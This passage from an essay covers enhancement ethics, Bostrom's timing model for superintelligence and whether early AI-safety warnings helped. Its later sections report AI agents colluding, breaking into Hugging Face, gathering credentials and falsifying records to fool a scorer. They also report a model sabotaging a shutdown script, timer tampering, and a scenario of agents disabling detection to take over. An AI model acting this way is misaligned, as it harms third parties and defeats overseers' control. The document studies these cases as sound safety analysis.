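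They added a second version for people who reply that any change is risky. In this version, a chemical leaks into the water supply and will slightly lower everyone's intelligence, but doctors can permanently raise it by the same amount with a treatment. Most of us would accept the treatment. Years later the chemical disappears, and people are about to become cleverer than they were before the leak. If nobody would want to put the chemical back, it is hard to see why a gain in intelligence was objectionable.

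Nordmann replied that the reversal test offers a false choice between believing that human nature is already optimal and endorsing enhancement. He thinks a person is not a collection of traits that engineers can enhance one by one. It is easy to say what a stronger or quicker person would be, but he doubts that anyone can say what a better humanity would be. He asks whether humanity would be better off if more people were like Gandhi or Martin Luther King, or whether a crowd of them would start fighting one another. He admits that his objection applies less simply to the story about the chemical.

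His complaint about dials is a good warning against boasting that a drug makes better people. But a person can want a better memory without any theory of human perfection, just as she can want to learn Spanish. The test is also less demanding than he suggests, because someone can meet it by explaining why a change in either direction would do harm. It can't show that an enhancement is possible or safe.

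Jürgen Habermas's objection to enhancement, in *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), concerns parents who choose their children's genes. A daughter can argue with the way her parents brought her up, but not with a decision they made before she was born, and he feared that she might no longer see herself as the author of her own life. One reply is that nobody chooses her own genes, and that a girl whose musical talent came by chance is no freer than one whose parents picked it. Habermas would answer that only the second girl's talent reflects someone else's plans for her. His objection is therefore strongest when parents choose a talent with a particular career in mind, and weak when they only avoid a disease.

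Michael Sandel argued in *The Case against Perfection* (2007) that people should appreciate talents as gifts. He thought that if talented people saw their talents as achievements, they would feel less obliged to share their earnings with less talented people. This is partly an untested prediction about how people would behave. Many rich people already credit themselves for their success without genetic engineering.

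Francis Fukuyama, in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), feared that equal rights would not survive if some people changed their shared human nature. But people already differ greatly in intelligence and strength, and the law still gives them equal rights, so differences alone don't destroy equality. Enhancement could destroy it if enhanced people became so powerful that they no longer needed anyone else's cooperation. Superintelligent machines would also pose this danger.

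In *AI Ethics*, Coeckelbergh objects to what the project of transcending human limits expresses. He compares it to Plato's dream of escaping the body for a world of pure forms, as Santoni de Sio (2021) notes in *Ethics of AI*. Coeckelbergh also draws on Hannah Arendt, who warned in the 1950s that scientific dreams could alienate people from the human condition. He fears that AI could become an "alienation machine" that people use to escape the planet and to avoid admitting that they are fragile, embodied and dependent.

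This charge fits Bernal's brains in cylinders very well. It is less fair to a woman of 75 who wants a drug against dementia so that she can go on recognising her grandchildren, because she wants more of an earthly, bodily life. The charge therefore applies to only some transhumanists. Ethicists can still discuss it now, without knowing whether the cylinders will ever work, because it concerns what people want and how they talk about old age.

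### An inheritance from eugenics?

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued in a 2024 paper that the values behind much of the effort to build general AI descend from twentieth-century eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. Their abbreviation TESCREAL covers seven movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. According to Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the two coined the term while Torres was curating a series of articles on eugenics.

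Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises the argument, which draws on two waves of eugenics. Eugenicists in the first wave wanted governments to decide who should reproduce, while in the second, individuals would use biotechnology to improve themselves and their children. Huxley connects the two, since he became president of the British Eugenics Society in 1959, two years after his essay on transhumanism. Gebru and Torres think old attitudes about race, class and disability persist among those who want to build general AI, and that the resulting systems harm marginalised people and concentrate power. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's institute, adds that company heads promise a utopia "any day now" while asking for trillions of dollars.

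In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan replies that the label is useful for showing outsiders what many people in Silicon Valley take for granted, but that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven views as holding them all. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will cost lives. They share some assumptions about the future, but Republicans and Democrats share a belief in elections, and nobody would call them a single movement. In its material on the paper, Globaia also warns that not everyone associated with these ideologies believes all of them.

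Brennan also thinks the disagreement is mostly about facts. Whether someone worries more about AI than climate change depends on whether they believe AI could kill everyone within thirty years, not on what they think about transhumanism. And Torres has called for slowing or halting technological innovation, which would lead to the deaths of disabled people and premature babies who depend on machines.

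The history doesn't settle whether general AI is dangerous or whether longer lives would be good. Many early campaigners for contraception were eugenicists, but that doesn't make contraception any worse. History is more relevant where an old assumption still affects decisions. If a company ranks people or machines on a single scale of intelligence and treats those at the top as more valuable, critics can object to the decisions that result. Their case would be stronger if they showed this for each company they criticize.

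Gebru and Torres have a better argument that doesn't depend on eugenics. Engineers can't test a system meant to do everything for everyone the way they can test one built for a defined task, so Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems with a clear scope. A transhumanist could accept this and work on an AI model that designs cancer drugs.

### What would delay cost the living?

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) makes the strongest link between the hope of transcending human limits and the fear of superintelligence. In 2013, Bostrom counted the vast number of people who might live in the future and concluded that reducing existential risk should come first. In the 2026 paper, he counts only people who are already alive and mostly advises moving quickly. He compares superintelligence to a risky operation for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, because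 everyone now alive will die if nobody cures ageing.

He begins with a simple choice between launching superintelligence now and never doing so. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. If it succeeds, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, whose chance of dying in a given year is about 0.07 per cent. At that constant rate people would live for around 1,400 more years on average. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

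(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97 per cent. If success brought only 20 extra years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

Bostrom then lets people wait while researchers make the system safer. In his model 2.5 per cent of the living die in each year of waiting, and the risk from a launch falls by a constant fraction each year. It is worth waiting as long as another year reduces the risk by more than the year's ordinary deaths cost. His formula gives these waiting times, with no discount for later years of life:

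| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |

A long wait makes sense only when the risk is high and falls at a moderate rate, because waiting achieves little if the risk hardly falls, and a short wait is enough if it falls fast.

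In more complex versions, he discounts later years, which usually lengthens the wait, and assumes life would be better after a successful launch, which shortens it. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can work with the finished system. He therefore suggests moving quickly until general AI is possible, then perhaps pausing for months or a few years before releasing it fully. Old, sick and poor people should usually want an earlier launch than young, comfortable people, since they have less to lose and less time to wait.

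The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If a harmless superintelligence had only a 1 per cent chance of delivering them, and people otherwise lived as long as they do now, the highest acceptable risk in the simple model would drop from 97 to about 25 per cent. At a 10 per cent chance, it would be 77 per cent. Someone who has read the earlier forecasts of an end to ageing may well put the chance below 100 per cent, although none of those forecasters had a superintelligence to help.

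The death rate in the timing model also overstates the harm of delay. Bostrom says that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.8 per cent of the eight billion now alive. His model uses 2.5 per cent, or 200 million a year, because it spreads deaths evenly over time, although most people alive today will die decades from now. With 0.8 per cent in his formula, a risk of 20 per cent that falls by a tenth each year would justify waiting about eleven years rather than eight months. The true wait would be somewhat shorter, because the death rate rises as today's population ages, but it would still be many years.

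Average life expectancy is also an odd thing to maximise. Hardly anyone would approve of a procedure that was certain to kill nine people in ten and let the tenth live for 1,400 years, yet it would raise the average from 40 to 140. Bostrom partly addresses this in later models by giving extra years less value the more of them a person has, but he reports that even substantial aversion to risk doesn't change the overall results much.

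### Häggström's objections

Olle Häggström has long admired Bostrom, but was shocked by his paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects first that it leaves out future generations, which Bostrom did so much to make philosophers consider. Bostrom says openly that he leaves them for later work, but Häggström calls this a "deniability clause" and holds him responsible for what he chose to publish first. Replying to readers below the LessWrong version, a commenter who is apparently Bostrom writes that he wouldn't endorse the paper's perspective all things considered, and that it may be one part of a more plausible view.

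That is a reasonable way to do philosophy. Bostrom keeps his argument conditional and says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. But a politician may remember the surgery comparison and forget these qualifications, and someone who quotes only the daily death toll leaves them out. The calculation also resembles the argument about ageing that Nordmann attacked in 2007, in which anyone who doubted the cure became an accomplice to murder.

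Häggström also objects that the model is based on people's well-being when it should be based on what they want. He expects most people would find it absurd to be asked what risk of extinction in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000. They may also want humanity to continue after them. Bostrom discusses people's concern for others, but only for those alive today, and he thinks old people's concern for the young roughly cancels out young people's concern for the old.

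Häggström's most important objection is that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree, though he doesn't demand unanimity, since that would amount to a ban. The comparison with surgery supports him, because a surgeon may not operate on a patient who refuses, even if the surgeon believes the operation would improve the patient's chances. Superintelligence would be like a single operation on eight billion patients, including those who refused.

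A dying patient could fairly answer that nobody asked for her consent to the delay either, and a majority vote against launching would be a heavy loss for her. But delay leaves her with a disease she already has, while a failed launch would kill healthy people. This difference is a reason not to leave the decision to the first company able to launch a superintelligence, even if it is unclear how anyone would hold such a vote.

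### Which questions are already practical?

Several questions about enhancement don't depend on forecasts. In the United States, some companies now rank embryos by predicted intelligence for parents who use IVF. A 2019 study estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos would gain about 2.5 IQ points on average, a small benefit that the companies could easily exaggerate. Regulators can check such claims today, and Habermas's worry about parents' plans for their children applies to these parents even if there is no gain.

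Implants also raise questions unrelated to transcendence. More than 350 blind people received artificial retinas from the company Second Sight, which gave them a little sight. The company later ran short of money and stopped supporting the implants, leaving some patients with obsolete electronics in their eyes and nobody to repair them. Regulators of speech implants should ask who will maintain the devices for decades, who may read the recordings, and whether patients can switch the devices off.

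Other questions remain conditional, and nobody needs to decide yet whether people who live for a thousand years should be allowed to have children, or whether a copy of a person's mind should get a vote. Philosophers can still learn from these questions. Nordmann himself accepts that asking whether you would choose your present body and mind if you could have any other is a good way to find out what you value. But a parliament drafting laws for thousand-year-olds or copied minds would have to guess nearly all the facts that mattered.

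The question of who may decide to launch a superintelligence also depends on whether anyone can build one, which nobody knows. But companies are already trying, and some of their leaders justify the attempt by saying a superintelligence would cure diseases. These leaders can already say what evidence they have for those cures, how much risk they would accept on other people's behalf, and whose permission they would seek.

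## What has early attention to superintelligence achieved, and what harm has it done?

A few people began working on the danger from superintelligence around 2000, when most AI researchers thought general AI was many decades away or avoided the subject. Enough has happened since to check some of their predictions and ask whether their work made anyone safer. It may have increased the danger, because several people who took the warnings seriously later founded AI companies.

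### Sixteen years of early work

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher, helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. At first he wanted to bring about superintelligence as quickly as possible, but he soon decided that a machine would be benevolent only if people designed it to be. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* described the goals and mental architecture such a machine would need. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, later gave the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. In *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that the greatest danger was that people would believe they understood AI when they didn't.

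The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) made more specific predictions. He argued that even a chess-playing robot, an example he chose because it sounds harmless, would be dangerous unless its designers took special care. It would resist being turned off, because it can't play chess while it is off. It would also try to break into other machines, copy itself and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

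Omohundro expected people to start designing safer systems. Instead, some listeners stood up red in the face and screamed at him, he recalls in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016). In Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), academics were still dismissing the idea of a machine whose goal justifies any means.

Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, where philosophers could study human extinction full-time. Oxford closed it in April 2024, after the faculty it belonged to had stopped it from hiring and raising money. Its most influential product was Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which Elon Musk and Bill Gates recommended. In a 2015 review, the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that giving a superintelligence minimal ethics shouldn't be as hard as the book suggests. He proposed choosing some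 admirable dead people and telling the machine to do nothing that most of them would have seriously objected to.

In 2016 six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley recast the worry about superintelligence as a set of ordinary computer science problems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* said people could discuss AI accidents productively without invoking extreme scenarios, and used a cleaning robot as an example. If the robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, it might close its eyes instead of cleaning. It might also knock over a vase that nobody told it to avoid, or put a wet mop into an electrical socket while experimenting. The researchers also asked how people could supervise work that takes too long to check, and how a robot trained in an office would behave in a factory.

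Two of the six, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, published a partial remedy in 2017 with colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind. They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by showing people pairs of short clips and asking which looked more like a backflip, so nobody had to define one. OpenAI later used the same method to make language models follow instructions and as part of ChatGPT's training.

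This is probably the most useful result of the early work, though companies would have needed something like it anyway, since people don't buy software that doesn't follow their instructions. Worry about superintelligence may only have made researchers start sooner.

### Predictions and behaviour

In the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI asked AI agents to break into software and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another managed to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

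The agents already knew how to work out the hidden strings without solving the tasks. But they had concluded from a published description of the test that an automated scorer would check how they had found the strings. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scorer. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) compares this with the boat that circled for points. METR had already reported a similar case in 2025, in which an OpenAI language model that was asked to make a program run faster tampered with the timer.

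| Early prediction | What researchers have seen |
|---|---|
| A system gets its reward by unintended means (*Concrete Problems*) | Often, and by increasingly elaborate methods |
| It breaks into other machines (Omohundro) | Agents broke into systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| It acquires resources (Omohundro) | Agents collected passwords and access, sometimes for the group's use rather than for their own tasks |
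| It copies itself (Omohundro) | Not among METR's or OpenAI's main findings |
| It resists being turned off (Omohundro) | Some models did in 2025 tests, but there is no known case in the Hugging Face attack |
| It behaves well until it is strong enough to stop (Bostrom) | Not in this attack, where agents discussed their plans openly |

In the 2025 shutdown tests, researchers at Palisade Research, a non-profit, gave models some simple maths problems and warned them that a script would soon shut the computer down. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when it had been told to allow the shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind then repeated the test with an instruction that the shutdown took priority over the maths, and the sabotage stopped. So the models were probably trying to finish the problems, not to stay on for its own sake. Omohundro's argument doesn't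 depend on AI systems valuing staying on for its own sake, but it implies resistance that is harder to remove than this.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face may not have been typical. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, of which only a small minority used the message board, and many of those had impossible tasks. But when the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and more than 90 per cent of them joined in. The share of all agents that took part may have been low mostly because few found the board.

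METR's account has limits. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read much of the evidence. OpenAI could redact non-public information. The investigators took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free computing.

### The machine they expected

Early writers mostly expected machines unlike language models. *Creating Friendly AI* assumed that people would design a machine's goals, and Omohundro's chess robot has one precise goal, but nobody writes down a language model's goals in full. The early literature also focused on a single machine that improves itself, while the agents of July 2026 were many copies of a few models that divided the work and sometimes interfered with one another.

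For a while this difference looked like good news. In June 2026, a month before the attack, Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* argued that language models understand instructions too well to make the early mistakes. Stuart Russell had imagined a superintelligence that seeks a cancer cure by giving everyone tumours, because that is the fastest way to run trials. When Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, it rejected the plan and explained why it was wrong. This is close to what Davis had hoped for in 2015.

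But agents can understand a rule and still break it. METR found that agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and unethical, and usually joined anyway. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's servers. Another agent, which had no authority over it, posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent went ahead. Other agents refused to take part, and some acted to stop the transfer of private data, so their training did some good.

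Scott Alexander made the case for the early writers in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, written before METR's findings came out. In Bostrom's best-known thought experiment, a machine told to make as many paperclips as possible turns the whole world into paperclips. Critics had said that language models made this story obsolete because they have no goals and only imitate people. Alexander thinks this was true only until companies began training models to complete long tasks, which rewards them for succeeding. He calls the attack a "textbook-perfect example" of the result.

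Others blame the engineers. In Häggström's *Going rogue*, cybersecurity professor Oli Buckley says that people built a test that measured success by whether the agents achieved an objective, and deliberately relaxed some security controls. Ann Dooms, a mathematician at the Brussels university VUB, complains that talking about the agents as if they were people hides serious technical blunders.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several warnings. One of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission in late May, but the people who handled a security incident in early July didn't realise what this meant. OpenAI also had software that checks a model's written reasoning for misconduct, but wasn't running it on these tests. It says this software would have alerted staff more than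 a day before the break-in. In later tests, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software OpenAI uses for ChatGPT.

All this makes the attack less mysterious, but it doesn't refute the early writers, who always expected people to specify goals badly and overlook ways out. It also suggests a limit to what early attention can achieve. By 2026 researchers had spent a decade studying systems that cheat for reward, and OpenAI had built a good tool for catching them, but nobody had made sure it was switched on.

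### From breaking in to taking over

The early writers' larger claim was that such behaviour could end in catastrophe. Thorstad separates three claims that people often run together:

- Power would help agents with many different goals to achieve them.
- Many intelligent agents would therefore pursue power.
- They would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

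Thorstad accepts that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. Even among bank robbers, very few want to rule the world. Supporting the argument for catastrophe requires showing that AI systems would care so little about people that they would accept disempowering everyone. Thorstad thinks existing examples, such as a program that learned to collect keys instead of opening chests, fall far short of showing this.

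The Hugging Face attack is a much better example than the keys. The agents in effect robbed a bank while noting that they shouldn't, which is evidence that some agents will pursue power at other people's expense. It is only weak evidence for the claim about humanity, because the agents were trying to pass a test, and nothing in METR's findings suggests that they had plans for the world beyond it.

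The philosopher Maarten Boudry adds that the agents didn't care about their own existence apart from the task, and that nothing suggests they resisted being stopped. METR's findings partly support him. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their score or end their run, because the results would help the others. Omohundro's self-protective chess robot would not do this. However, many of the volunteers believed they had already spoiled their chances, so they had little to lose. A group whose members sacrifice themselves can also be harder to stop than one machine that protects itself.

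Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, is far more worried. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. She describes how agents might then set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, disable the systems meant to detect it, and recruit newer models, while the company hands them more and more of its work. She expects agents to be able to set up such an operation within about six months.

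Cotra's percentage is hard to assess because nobody knows the total distance it is measured against. The agents also made little effort to hide from people. About 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR examined contained falsified records, but these were small tests, and the falsifications were meant to fool the automated scorer. Cotra replies that the same techniques would have worked on records that people read, and that agents could easily have used them that way. I think her prediction is the most useful part of the essay. If capable agents have had many opportunities by the middle of 2027 and none has tried to set up such an operation, that will count against her.

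### Did the warnings start the race?

People who feared superintelligence also helped to create the companies that are now trying to build it. Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's three founders, wrote his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence and said in a 2011 interview that AI was his number one risk for the century. In 2010 he and his co-founder Demis Hassabis attended the Singularity Institute's conference, the Singularity Summit, hoping to interest the investor Peter Thiel, one of the institute's main donors. Thiel became one of DeepMind's first backers.

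The evidence about OpenAI is more direct. In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he recommended Bostrom's book. That May, in an email later made public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. Altman and Musk announced OpenAI that December. In 2021 Amodei and others left to found Anthropic, largely because they disagreed with OpenAI about safety. *Concrete Problems* had six authors, one of whom co-founded OpenAI and two of whom co-founded Anthropic.

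Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate general AI. He said Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing Yudkowsky, who wants to shut OpenAI down, but the email and the history of DeepMind make the claim believable.

So fear of superintelligence helped create these companies, much as Szilard's fear of a German atomic bomb helped produce an American one. It is much harder to say whether general AI will come sooner as a result. Neural networks took off in 2012, when researchers in Toronto won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and Google researchers invented the design behind today's language models in 2017. Neither advance required worrying about superintelligence, and large companies would have built powerful language models eventually.

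Still, OpenAI was quicker than its rivals to spend heavily on larger language models, and ChatGPT's success pushed Google and others to hurry. ChatGPT also depended on the method safety researchers had developed in the backflip experiment. I suspect the warnings brought the race forward by a few years at most, but I can't rule out that they made almost no difference.

Altman's argument to Musk also deserves some blame. The argument was that if somebody is bound to build superintelligence, it seems better for the builder to be careful. But anyone who thinks they are more careful than the leader can make the same argument, and each new company gives the others a reason to go faster. The argument would be stronger if the careful companies had slowed down when they were ahead.

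### A change of tone in philosophy

The two versions of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on the ethics of AI give some idea of how philosophers' views have changed. The 2020 version discussed superintelligence under the heading "Singularity" and said that nobody had investigated the assumptions behind it in detail. Its closing question was how much of the philosophy and ethics of AI was really about AI rather than "an imagined technology".

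The 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article says that the discussion "has moved to the mainstream", and that philosophy journals which used to ignore AI now publish papers on it. The revision drops the earlier version's closing doubt about imagined technology. It describes the two sides on existential risk as hardened, and does not say that the pessimists have won. It sees more movement in the debate on instrumental convergence, and notes that some of the discussion is turning to the risks of AI in general. Both versions justify discussing superintelligence on the ground that the sceptics might be wrong.

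The philosopher Vincent Müller wrote both versions. He has argued against part of the case for existential risk, which makes the change more telling, though it is still one person's reading of the field. The encyclopedia attributes the shift partly to AI's rapid progress, so ChatGPT may have contributed more to it than the early papers did. Those papers did give philosophers who became interested after 2022 arguments to examine.

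### Statements and promises

Governments took up the subject soon after the 2023 statement on extinction. That November, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that warned of possible catastrophic harm from the most capable models, and Britain set up its AI Safety Institute. In May 2024, sixteen companies promised in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they would set themselves.

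Early attention to superintelligence probably had its clearest effect on policy when ministers began asking for proposals, because people who had studied misuse and loss of control for years already had some to offer. ChatGPT would have made governments pay attention to AI in any case, but it doesn't explain why their first summit concentrated on those dangers rather than on jobs or bias.

Later statements included stronger demands. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry signed it. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had signed the 2023 statement, did not. By July 2026, when the "Pacing the Frontier" letter appeared, the speed of development had become a separate issue.

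A company can easily sign a statement about extinction, so promises to stop are a better test of what early attention has achieved. Anthropic made the best known promise in September 2023, when it said it would pause the training of more powerful models if its safeguards weren't adequate. It withdrew the pledge in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. That may be a sensible choice for one company, since a rival might take its place. But a promise that doesn't apply in a close race gives no protection in the situation that people worried about most.

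In the summer of 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. OpenAI calls the attack a "warning shot" and says the delays have been costly. Two decades of warnings had not been enough to bring about such a pause, which followed a real break-in at another company. The warnings did affect how OpenAI's staff used the time, because they spent some of it training models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from other agents.

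Alexander also mentions two new proposals in Congress. One would require AI companies to publish the case for their systems' safety, report serious incidents and submit to audits, and the other would require them to be able to turn their systems off quickly. He welcomes both, but says it may be too soon to credit the attack for them. The first bill had already been through earlier versions.
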